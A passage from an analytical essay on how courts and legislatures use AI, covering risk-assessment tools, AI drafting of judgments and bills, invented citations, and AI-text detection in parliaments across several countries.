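Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too much on these tools. This is reassuring about bail and sentencing, where judges have firm views and make the same kind of decision every day. It is weaker evidence about a new benefits officer with a long queue, because research on automation bias finds that workload affects how people respond to advice. Average reliance can also look reasonable when an official rejects good advice in familiar cases and accepts bad advice in unfamiliar ones.

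An agency could test for this by adding some wrong recommendations to practice files and counting how many its staff notice. It should include correct ones too, because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In live cases, it could withhold advice at random, as Dane County did, to show how often officials would have made the same decision without it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review that pooled 22 studies and found that the use of risk tools was associated with fewer people behind bars and less reoffending. But the reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and most compared periods or places that could have differed in other ways. For example, a court that adopts a risk score as part of a wider bail reform may jail fewer people because of the reform's other changes. The Dane County trial, which found almost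 no effect, avoids that problem, so it deserves more weight than the average of weaker studies, although it covers only one county.

### Advice in ordinary language

Most of the tools in these studies produce a score by combining a few recorded facts in a fixed formula. An LLM can read a police officer's statement, point out that a witness contradicts it, and explain to the judge why release seems safe. The modest effects of the simpler tools therefore don't show that LLM advice would have little influence.

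LLMs could make judges' overrides less useful. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have succeeded by using facts that the algorithm lacked. If an LLM has read the whole file, a judge will have fewer such facts, and more of her disagreements with it may be mistakes. She would still know things the LLM didn't from what she saw and heard in court. But she may find it harder to reject a well-written explanation than a number, even if the explanation leaves something out.

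A trial of LLM advice should compare judges who get no advice, judges who get only a recommendation, and judges who get a recommendation with reasons. If adding reasons made judges more likely to accept good and bad recommendations alike, and by the same amount, the reasons would be persuading judges without helping them tell good advice from bad. Researchers would also need cases with outcomes they can check, which are common in bail but rare in disputes over what the law means.

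### Drafting common ground

AI can also advise groups of citizens who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the "Habermas Machine", which they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it in Britain on divisive questions such as immigration and the minimum wage.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. An LLM drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write a revised one.

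Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and more informative. Groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements took account of critics in the minority as well as the majority view. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

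Members had more control here than a defendant has over a risk score, since they supplied the opinions, could object to the draft and were not bound by the result. But the main measure of success was whether people liked the statement, and a vague statement can please everyone. A group that disagrees about electric scooters might endorse "safe streets and affordable travel" and remain just as divided over whether the speed limit should be 15 or 25 km/h. The clarity ratings suggest that the statements had some substance, but they don't show that a council could turn them into law.

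Participants also exchanged views through the AI rather than directly with one another. This saves time and stops the loudest person from dominating, but members never have to respond to someone affected by the issue, such as a neighbour who was hit by a scooter. An assembly could use the drafts to find where its members already agree, and spend its meetings on the choices the drafts leave open.

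## How courts use AI now

Outside experiments, courts use AI mostly to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, summarise files and suggest edits. Reports from China describe software that drafts much of a ruling, and an American arbitration body offers an AI system that drafts a whole award. In both cases a person reviews the draft, so how much AI shapes the decision depends largely on how carefully that person checks it.

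### Transcripts, translations and summaries

India's lower courts had about 47.6 million cases waiting in early 2026, three-quarters of them for more than a year, according to Patrika, a Hindi newspaper. The AI tools it describes handle supporting tasks, not the decisions themselves. Software has translated about 100,000 Supreme Court judgments into Indian languages. The Supreme Court is introducing a program that flags filings with missing documents. Nine High Courts use a tool called Adalat AI to record testimony and cross-examination, and five more are trying it.

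An error in an AI transcript can change a case. If the software writes "I did see him" when the witness said "I didn't see him", an appeal court may later rely on the wrong version. The witness and the lawyers can easily correct the mistake that afternoon, but probably not a year later. It is therefore worth having staff check AI transcripts soon after a hearing, as the Supreme Court already does for its constitutional hearings.

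India's government has ruled out AI for court decisions for now, and the Chief Justice of India has given a similar assurance, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. At an event in September 2026, Supreme Court judge N V Anjaria argued that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases but should not decide any one of them. IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports that the Chief Justice of the Gujarat High Court, speaking at the same event, called for clear rules on which tasks only people should do.

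Judges in England and Wales have piloted AI on a similar range of tasks. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists summarising, transcribing, redacting, rewriting in accessible language, building chronologies and analysing documents. The pilots also examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed.

It is hard to decide how thoroughly a court should check an AI program's work. Suppose a program turns 2,000 pages into a list of 60 dated events. The judge can compare each event with its source in a couple of hours, but to find an event the program left out, she has to read all 2,000 pages, which is the work the program was meant to save. A court could instead have staff read a sample of complete files during a pilot and count the important omissions. If they found none in 100 files, the true share of files with such omissions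 could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be tolerable in a parking dispute, but much less so where one missed letter could lead to someone losing their home.

### Help with a finished judgment

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, was the first judge known to have written part of a judgment with an AI tool. He used ChatGPT in 2023 and called it "jolly useful", according to Legal Cheek, a legal news site. He took full responsibility for the text, and said that he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable.

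Birss now uses AI after he has finished a judgment. He uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that the chatbot is not always correct but often finds places where he could be clearer. Judges also use AI to suggest how to anonymise judgments they have already written, especially in family cases. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes a speech in which Birss explained that judges can reject any suggestion.

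The judge chooses the result and writes down her reasons before the software processes the text, so a bad suggestion is unlikely to change who wins. A summary is riskier because she reads it before she decides. Late suggestions can still do harm. If the software removes a child's name but leaves in the village and the school, neighbours may work out who the child is.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, is stricter. Under its guidelines, which appear in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, AI has no present role in making decisions or preparing the reasons for them. The court says this is because AI does not engage in a reasoning process. That is a weak basis for the rule, since people dispute whether models reason, and the answer may change as models improve. Even if a model could reason well, a judge would still have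 a duty to have reasons of her own.

### Reports from China

The boldest claims about AI in court concern China. Patrika describes a court in Hangzhou where an AI tool examined the evidence and arguments in ten disputes over loans and agreements and produced decisions, which a human judge then assessed. All ten cases took 30 minutes in total, so the judge had at most an average of three minutes for each. Patrika also reports that in property disputes the software identifies the main legal questions and, after the hearing, writes 70 per cent of the judgment. It names no source for either claim, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese courts usually work.

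The 70 per cent figure would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate, because much of any judgment is routine text. In a ten-paragraph ruling on the peeling paint, seven paragraphs might name the parties, recount the procedure and set out what each side claimed. Software could write all seven while the judge made every decision that mattered. But if one of them also contained the finding that the wall was dry, the software would have decided the case. Figures on how often judges change the result in a draft, and how long they spend on each draft, would be more useful.

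Other figures cover online filing and remote hearings, which have little to do with judging and don't require AI. Patrika reports that 98 per cent of 70,635 "smart court" cases in 2023 were filed online and nearly all had a remote hearing.

According to Patrika, a 2022 guideline from China's Supreme People's Court calls for courts to use AI tools by 2025 and to make full use of AI in the judicial process by 2030. Full use need not mean that AI has the final say. In an August lecture, Sir Geoffrey Vos, head of civil justice in England and Wales, noted that China's model for criminal sentencing keeps a human in the loop (Vos, 2026, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*). He also wondered how closely judges would check the machine's advice as they grew more confident in it.

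### Arbitration by consent

Companies can go further than courts in using AI because they can agree to let someone other than a judge settle their dispute. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes. Vos describes the procedure, which would work roughly as follows for a roofer who claims $20,000 from a builder.

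1. The roofer and the builder agree to use the service. It takes only disputes between two parties and below a ceiling, which Vos has seen given as both $25,000 and $50,000.
2. They submit their documents. There is no hearing, so nobody questions the builder about a promise he made on site and never wrote down.
3. The AI system evaluates the merits of the claim and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator tests the reasoning and evaluates the decision.
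5. If the builder loses and refuses to pay, the roofer can ask a court to enforce the award. The builder might object that an award drafted by a machine conflicts with public policy, which is a ground for refusing enforcement under the New York Convention, the main treaty on arbitration awards.

Despite its name, the AI arbitrator is on the second or third rung of the ladder, because a person reviews every draft. eBay's private system goes further. According to Vos, it resolves 90 per cent of its disputes without human intervention.

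Vos sees no objection in principle if competent businesses agree to such methods, but consent means less when the alternative is poor. Suppose a court offers the homeowner and the painter a machine's ruling today or a judge in fourteen months. The painter may accept the machine only because he needs the money this month. A government that let court delays grow could then point to high take-up as proof that people like machine rulings. Vos asks for fully informed consent, but the court would also have to offer a human hearing within a reasonable time.

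### The debate in England and Wales

On 9 October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which permits AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Legal Cheek reports that, under its central rule, AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. Judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and they remain fully accountable.

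Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. This protects confidential files, but the tools cannot look up a recent case unless the court supplies it. One central steering group oversees all new tools. This should keep out unsafe products, but it could also leave every judge with the same tool.

Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, has warned of a gradual loss of independence. She described a drift from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and eventually standardised outcomes, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*. The October rule forbids the last step, but the pilots have already included summaries. Even if a judge always obeyed the rule, her decisions could increasingly follow the software's descriptions of cases.

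Pressure on courts to use AI is growing. In June 2026 the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the crown courts, which try serious crimes, and a tool that helps judges find cases ready for trial. His ministry will first test the assistants in controlled conditions. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the government to publish the results, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be 'too much for society to comprehend'*. Publication would let outsiders see how many errors the assistants made and how many the users caught.

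Vos reports that almost all litigants now take their problem to a chatbot before they see a lawyer, and that more cases are reaching the courts. He sees this as better access to justice. Lord Reed, President of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that courts may have to use AI to cope with the extra claims, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Courts could have to 'fight fire with fire' as AI spreads* (2026).

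Vos and Reed differ more over decisions. In April 2026 Vos predicted that programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges (Local Government Lawyer, *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*). In his August lecture he suggested they might start with tasks that are largely calculation, such as assessing damages for an injury or valuing shares. He expects people to accept machine rulings in small disputes because the rulings will be quicker and cheaper (Legal Futures, *Vos: Humans "likely to accept" AI judges for small disputes*). But he thinks AI advice to judges on who should win is still some way off in common-law countries.

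Reed asked an audience of students to imagine AI deciding a dispute over a child against them. He doubted that they would trust the process, and warned that AI without proper checks could destroy trust in the courts (Botsford, 2026, *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*). Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, accepts that AI can help judges manage huge fraud cases but thinks it should never replace them, because it cannot empathise (Irish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

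These judges are partly talking about different cases. A parent can fear an AI ruling on custody and still accept one on a $900 refund, and empathy matters much less in valuing a shareholding. Vos himself wants to preserve the right to a human judge for anyone who has not agreed to a machine's ruling. The harder disagreement is over routine cases that matter greatly to the loser, such as an eviction for two months' unpaid rent. Vos's economic argument and Reed's concern about trust both apply to those cases.

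Vos thinks the hardest problem is drawing the line between a machine-assisted decision and a machine-made one, because AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it. He expects a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions to approve them under pressure of time and cost. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A court that wants real review has to set aside those hours, which limits how much time AI can save.

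The main conclusion of a Law Society report published on 5 October 2026 is that AI agents in the courts would compound the faults of a failing justice system, according to *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT. The court service has spent more than £1 billion on digital reform but still handles over eight million paper forms a year. One online service for money claims sends a case offline if it has more than one defendant without a lawyer.

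Courts could gain more at first from routine improvements, such as digitising records, than from AI judgment. An AI agent that cannot see a tenant's letter because it is in a paper file will handle her case badly, however well it reasons. The uses with the widest support in the Law Society's report are checking that filings are complete, sending cases to the right place and scheduling hearings. The report also warns that people who cannot use AI may lose access to justice if it becomes the way into the court system.

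### What the law allows

English courts could not introduce machine rulings on their own, even if judges and the public wanted them. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Vos thinks an AI system can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Either way, he argues, the right to a human judge is so entrenched that only legislation could remove it. Parliament would then have to decide, among other things, whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

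The European Union's AI Act also allows AI to advise judges. Vos reads Article 14 as treating AI in justice systems as high-risk and requiring effective human oversight. Patrika gives August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's effect on courts will depend largely on what regulators accept as effective oversight.

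The National Center for State Courts' *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) advises American state courts to match human oversight of AI to the risk. It calls for a human in the loop for high-risk uses, but only a human on the loop, who monitors the process and its outcomes, for minimal-risk uses. This saves effort for the cases that need it, as long as courts classify tasks by their effect on the result. For example, a summary of evidence can influence a verdict more than suggested wording in the judge's reasons, even though the summary may look clerical.

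Some judiciaries are still writing their rules on AI. South Africa's judges discussed a draft policy at their conference in July 2026 and, after concerns about governance and data security, sent it to a committee to finish. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, published guidelines on AI in the administration of justice in December 2025, as Prince notes in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*.

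### Invented cases

A South African case shows why courts need such rules. In January 2025 Judge E Bezuidenhout found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application for leave to appeal existed, and one of those was cited incorrectly. The judge entered another of the citations into ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and relevant. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that it was neither. The lawyers had to pay the costs of the extra hearings themselves.

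A newer model connected to a legal database might have given the right answer, but the only safe way to check a citation is to read the case. Another South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, distinguishes AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance", the role in which ChatGPT failed.

Critics point to invented cases in judgments as well as in lawyers' documents. Vos calls this argument against AI "entirely flawed" because he thinks anyone who puts out false material under their own name deserves the blame, whether it came from a trainee or an LLM. He is right about the blame, but mistakes by judges are harder to correct. The other side and the judge can both catch an invented case in a lawyer's document before it does any harm, but when a judge cites one, the parties are already subject to an order and may need to appeal.

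Courts could prevent most of these mistakes at little expense by using ordinary software to compare every citation with an official database before a judgment goes out and block any that did not match. The software would not catch a real case cited for something it did not hold, so someone would still have to read the cases that the result depended on.

### The lawsuit against a Nevada judge

In August 2026 an American federal court considered whether a litigant could sue a judge for allegedly leaving a decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips had filed five motions in a Nevada family court. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous for lacking a phrase that local rules require. Phillips claimed that the motions contained the phrase, but not in capital letters. He inferred that an AI program had therefore missed it and that the judge had not checked (Yona, *No Can Sue*).

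The inference is weak, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) adds that no fact in the federal ruling supports the claim that Parlade used AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was also at least Phillips's tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state courts, and none of the others had succeeded.

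Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit permanently on 12 August 2026. American judges have absolute immunity from such suits, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously, unless the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI could not be a judicial act. Navarro considered the kind of act, not how the judge had carried it out. She held that immunity covered the alleged conduct because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and Phillips did not allege that anything had happened outside Parlade's chambers. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and her reasoning on immunity did not require her to decide whether a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to it.

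This is a sensible rule for lawsuits, because if a bare allegation of AI use could defeat immunity, any litigant who lost could make the judge defend herself in a second court. But it leaves people to rely mainly on appeals, and an appeal court normally sees a judge's reasons without seeing how she produced them. If a judge signed a plausible ruling written by software without reading it, the loser might never find out. England's promise that judges remain fully accountable has the same weakness. Courts could reduce this weakness by keeping a confidential log of which tool a judge used, what it produced and what she changed, and letting an appeal court inspect the log when a litigant had real grounds for suspicion.

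## How legislatures and ministries use AI to write law

A bill has to get past drafters, committees and a vote, so more people have a chance to catch a mistake in an AI-drafted bill than in an AI-drafted ruling, which a judge can sign alone. But they may not check carefully if they don't know that AI wrote it. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, took up a bill to spare residents the cost of replacing a stolen water meter, and passed it unanimously. Six days later its chief sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed that ChatGPT had drafted all of it, in seconds rather than the usual days, according to Raconteur.

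This was an easy case because Rosário had already chosen the aim, the bill was short, and few people object to helping victims of theft. The vote shows that councillors were happy with the text, but it doesn't show that they would have spotted an error in a longer one. Rosário wanted partly to make a point about the future. Three years later, legislators and their aides use AI for much of their ordinary work, often without telling anyone.

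### Finding the problem and the evidence

Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, is trying to use AI at nearly every step of law-making. Its platform, AI-Quryltai, is meant to analyse public complaints, draft provisions, screen bills for corruption risks and contradictions, estimate their effects, and monitor laws in force. It is still in pilot testing, according to the state news agency Qazinform (*Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*).

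The first of these tasks affects which problems parliament notices. If 2,000 parents write in about online games and 40 about a dangerous school bus, software that counts letters will put games first, although the bus may be more urgent. The Qurultay plans to add what deputies learn from meeting voters and visiting the regions, which could correct for this if deputies treat it as more than a supplement.

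The US Congress is moving more cautiously on research. The Library of Congress has asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members and their staff (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026)). The Service also plans to spend 12 months comparing five commercial AI tools, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The comparison could show how often each tool omits important information, which is hard to notice in a single briefing.

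Individual members already use AI on their own. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) describes how an opponent heckled Canadian MP Scott Reid in September 2026 while he was trying to ask a question in the House. Reid asked an AI tool which rule the heckling broke so that he could report it to the clerk. The clerk knows the rules and could have corrected a wrong answer at once, but a wrong figure in a research briefing can go unnoticed much longer because everyone who quotes it assumes that somebody else checked it.

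### Drafts that take longer to repair than to write

In the US House of Representatives, the Office of Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan team of lawyers, turns members' ideas into statutory language. Congressional aides and outside groups now send it drafts produced with Claude or ChatGPT. In August 2026 Politico reported that the office spends longer fixing these drafts than it would writing the bills from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) traces that comparison to one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials in all, but the published accounts give no timings.

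The claim is plausible, though, partly because drafts by people cause the same problem. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told a House subcommittee in March that text from outside authors takes significantly more time to review, whether a human or a computer wrote it, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language account of the Politico story. AI lets many more people produce such text.

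Wade Ballou, Burke's predecessor, gave an example of what goes wrong. A member may want to give people money through the tax system, and the drafter has to know whether that means a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Ballou expects AI to miss such nuances. A deduction reduces the income on which a person pays tax, while a credit reduces the tax itself. If *t* is the tax rate on a person's last dollars of income, then

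saving from a deduction of *D* = *t* × *D*

saving from a credit of *C* = *C*

Suppose a legislator promises "$2,000 in tax relief" to anyone who insulates a home. She means a refundable credit, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax, but the AI drafts a deduction.

| Household | Tax rate on last dollars | Saving from $2,000 deduction | Saving from $2,000 refundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
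| Owes no income tax | 0% | $0 | $2,000 |
| Moderate income | 12% | $240 | $2,000 |
| High income | 37% | $740 | $2,000 |

The mistaken word "deduction" has turned equal help for every household into help that grows with income and leaves out the poorest. If Congress passed the bill, the tax authority would have to apply it as written, and a family that had bought insulation could not claim the missing money by pointing to the member's speeches. Courts sometimes correct a drafting mistake that makes a law absurd, but a deduction for insulation is a sensible policy, so a court would have little reason to think Congress had meant something else. Congress would probably have to pass a new act to correct the mistake.

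The other two options would change the bill again. With an exclusion, a payment such as a rebate from an energy company would not count as income. With a grant, an agency would pay people directly, and Congress would have to provide the money. The choice between them decides who benefits and who runs the scheme.

Other errors are just as easy to miss. AI drafts sometimes define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. They also cite existing statutes incorrectly. Software can check citations against the statute book, but it can't detect that a member wanted to include tribal nations unless someone has recorded that intention.

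This helps explain why repairing an AI draft can take longer than writing a new one. When lawyers draft from the member's aim, they ask about anything unclear and then write the text. If they are given an AI draft instead, they have to work out which provisions the member chose and which the model filled in, and the aide who sent it may not know. Engadget reports that aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply.

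TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the working method of Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the period after the Second World War. Members first agreed on a policy in concept. Hussey then questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statute. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee began to demand legislative text before it considered a policy, so text could come before anyone had settled its purpose. AI makes it even easier to produce text without first asking about consequences and alternatives.

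TaxProf Blog also describes a hopeful possibility, in which staff use AI in repeated steps rather than asking it for a finished bill. An aide could have a model question her as Hussey would have done, asking, for example, whether the bill should benefit households that owe no tax, or what happens if the owner sells the house a month later. She could then send the lawyers her answers instead of a draft, which would save them the time they now spend guessing.

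The office needs that time. It prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many lawyers, but 58 per cent of its lawyers now have less than ten years' service. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, in early 2025, it received 5,623 requests, 72 per cent more than two years earlier. The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI. If the office falls behind, members may introduce AI drafts without sending them to the lawyers.

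The lawyers are also short of tools. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that the House has conditionally approved several commercial products for its staff, including Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro. But the drafting office has no access to commercial AI, according to The Insider. It does have the Comparative Print Suite, a narrower program that shows how a bill would change existing law. If the program can't place a change, it returns an error instead of guessing. A lawyer then knows which passages she still has to check, which makes the program much safer than a chatbot for this task.

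So far there is little sign that AI has changed what Congress enacts. The Insider reports that nobody has identified a wholly AI-written bill among those put to a vote in either chamber. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a blog analysis by Decker, ran the text of every bill and speech from two Congresses through an AI detector. Decker found that members and staff had adopted AI widely, but that the bills they proposed were no different and that AI users were no more productive after he accounted for their earlier productivity. The Capitol's lawyers may be correcting the worst drafts before anyone introduces them, in which case the harm from AI would be extra work for those lawyers rather than worse laws.

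### Kazakhstan's bill on children's safety

In November 2026 the Qurultay announced a bill on children's digital and information safety, which it calls the country's first AI-generated bill. A legal model built on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts helped draft more than 120 amendments to existing law and flag possible contradictions. That many acts make about 320 billion pairs, and no team of lawyers could check them all for conflicts.

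The deputies who sponsored Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill reviewed and refined every AI proposal, with help from outside lawyers and security experts. According to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, the bill now goes to the government for review, while a parliamentary working group continues to refine it. It is therefore too early to judge how good the draft is. It would be useful to publish the AI's original proposals next to the final text, so that outsiders could count what the reviewers changed.

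Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, says that AI does not determine the content of public policy. But Dinara Zakiyeva, a deputy speaker and co-author of the bill, says the platform helped to develop its measures. One of them makes a substantial policy choice by hiding every unlabelled or unverified app and game from children. It would block harmful games, but also a free mathematics app by a teacher who never applied for a label. A law that blocked only products found to be dangerous would keep that app available, but some harmful products would also remain available until they were identified. Deputies may have weighed these options and preferred the stricter one. If the model proposed it and they only improved the wording, then AI did shape the policy, and it went beyond supplying knowledge to choosing the law's direction, a distinction Zamboni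 draws.

### Amendments and Metsola's warning

Once a bill reaches a committee, members propose amendments, which AI makes easy to write. Staff at the European Parliament increasingly receive AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that don't exist. In one case, legal experts needed two days to show that an AI tool had given a member incorrect legal advice, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

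Roberta Metsola accepts that AI can help to draft amendments. But in November 2026 she warned members of the European Parliament that it can't replace debate or the critical thinking that complex legal decisions need, and that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. She also wants the Parliament to be open about how it uses AI.

The Parliament has required its staff to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but elected members, who have the most power over the law, do not yet have to disclose using it for speeches or amendments. New guidelines will call for transparency, careful checking of all output, and keeping confidential documents off public platforms. The Parliament may have to amend its Rules of Procedure to make these requirements binding on members.

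In the summer of 2026, the office of US Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, accidentally disclosed its use of AI when it submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's summary still contained the words "Claude responded:" and a time-stamp. The Washington Post (2026) reports that Luna was unembarrassed and said most staff use AI. According to The Insider, she maintained that a person had written the amendment itself, which nobody outside her office can easily confirm.

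The best argument for AI drafting is that it could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) points out that when policy becomes too much for legislators' own resources, lobbyists offer them free expertise, research and drafting in the hope of influencing the result. If a member with two aides wants to regulate landlords, the only draft available to her may be one from the landlords' association. AI could give her an alternative. Bruce Schneier concedes to Raconteur that AI could make a mistake nobody notices, but says an intern could too. He calls AI "just another flawed process" and thinks it would be hard to do worse than lobbyists.

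His comparison is fair to the member with two aides, but it leaves out the people who have to check her work. A lobbyist's draft usually comes from a specialist, and everyone can see whose interests it serves. An AI draft may cite a law that doesn't exist, and its slant, if it has one, is harder to trace. Lobbyists can use AI too. If an aide and a landlords' association each produce 50 amendments in an afternoon, and the committee's lawyers, who are shared across the legislature, need half an hour to check each one, those lawyers have 50 more hours of work.

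That is a reason to fund those lawyers as well as chatbots for members' offices. A legislature could also require every sponsor, whatever tool she used, to explain in her own words what each amendment would change and who would be worse off. This requirement would protect the public better than an "AI-assisted" label, which will mean little if nearly everyone has to use it, because an aide who had pasted in a chatbot's answer would struggle with follow-up questions in committee.

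AI can also reduce some of the work of handling amendments. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, thinks members must stay responsible for drafting and assessing laws but that AI can help organise large numbers of amendments. If AI groups 600 amendments by the clause they affect, staff can check the result quickly. Summarising them is riskier, since a summary could combine "raises the tax threshold" and "raises the tax threshold for companies" in one line, and one of them might never get its own vote.

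### How much parliamentary text AI writes

Newspapers and researchers have tried to measure AI use in parliaments with AI-text detectors, and their results differ widely. In September 2026 The Economist reported that AI had drafted one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from nearly none in 2024. The newspaper ran contributions of more than 100 words through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram's maker claims one false alarm in 24,000 texts, and the detector flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT's release.

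Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a detector whose workings anyone can inspect. They took 1,400 older texts from each of the British and Swedish parliaments, had an LLM summarise each one, and then had LLMs write a full text from each summary. By comparing the original and generated texts, the detector learned a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To classify a new text, it adds up the weights of the words and pairs in it, and labels the text as LLM-generated if the total is zero or more. No single word decides the label. The LLMs tended to write "United Kingdom" where people wrote "UK", but changing this to "UK" in one AI-written passage lowered its score only from 13.6 to 8.8.

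The researchers ran the detector on whole texts and then on separate paragraphs, flagging a text in the second test if at least one paragraph looked AI-written. Of British texts from the first four months of 2026, the whole-text test flagged 2 per cent and the paragraph test flagged 15 per cent. The paragraph test produces more false alarms because each paragraph adds another chance of one. If that chance is 0.2 per cent per paragraph, a text with 12 paragraphs has a 2.4 per cent chance of a false alarm and one with 40 paragraphs has nearly 8 per cent. But the paragraph test flagged only 2.4 per cent of British texts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the texts it flagged in 2026 probably do contain AI writing. None of the British or Swedish texts disclosed the use of AI.

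In the Netherlands, journalists ran members' opening statements in parliamentary debates through Pangram. They found that 68 of the 150 members had given at least one speech with AI-generated text, counting only text that Pangram rated as at least half AI-generated (Anews' *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (2026)). The Economist also mentions another analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament, but doesn't explain how much AI text a proposal needed to count.

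| Parliament | Texts examined | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (The Economist) | Speeches in debates | Words | 10% |
| Britain (Suvanto and colleagues) | Written statements, early 2026 | Whole texts / texts with at least one AI paragraph | 2% / 15% |
| Sweden (Suvanto and colleagues) | Motions, 2025–26 | Whole texts / texts with at least one AI paragraph | 6% / 9% |
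| Netherlands (Anews) | Opening statements | Members with at least one AI speech | 45% |
| Norway (The Economist) | Proposed laws | Proposals containing AI text | 33% |

These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking countries. If 150 members each gave 40 speeches a year and 68 of them used AI for one speech, 45 per cent of members would have used AI, but only about 1 per cent of speeches would be AI-written. The two British studies also covered different people. Ministers use written statements to make announcements, and The Economist found that ministers' speeches, which professional teams write, rarely contain AI text. Heavy use of AI is concentrated among some backbenchers, and more than half of British MPs barely use AI. Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing even their own British and Swedish results, because AI text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other.

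News reports have blurred these differences further. LBC's *Concern for accuracy as AI found to be used* gives the British result as 243 of 4,200 "speeches", or around 5 per cent. The texts were written statements, and the count starts in 2021, so the overall percentage doesn't show how quickly the share has grown.

Even an accurate detector measures wording rather than judgement. The Dutch members all admitted using AI but said they mainly used it to shorten texts, improve sentences or refine arguments. A member who spent a week with flood victims and had AI tidy her notes could score higher on a detector than one who read out a lobbyist's speech. Still, wording can carry opinions. Decker found that AI-written speeches in Congress were substantially more socially progressive, after allowing for the member's own ideology, and that AI use spread as staff moved between offices. A member could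 therefore gradually adopt a chatbot's phrasing because of the staff she hired.

The Norwegian figure, if it holds up, deserves the most attention because it concerns proposed laws, whose wording binds people once parliament passes them, rather than speeches, which change the law only if they persuade someone.

### Continuous revision in the United Arab Emirates

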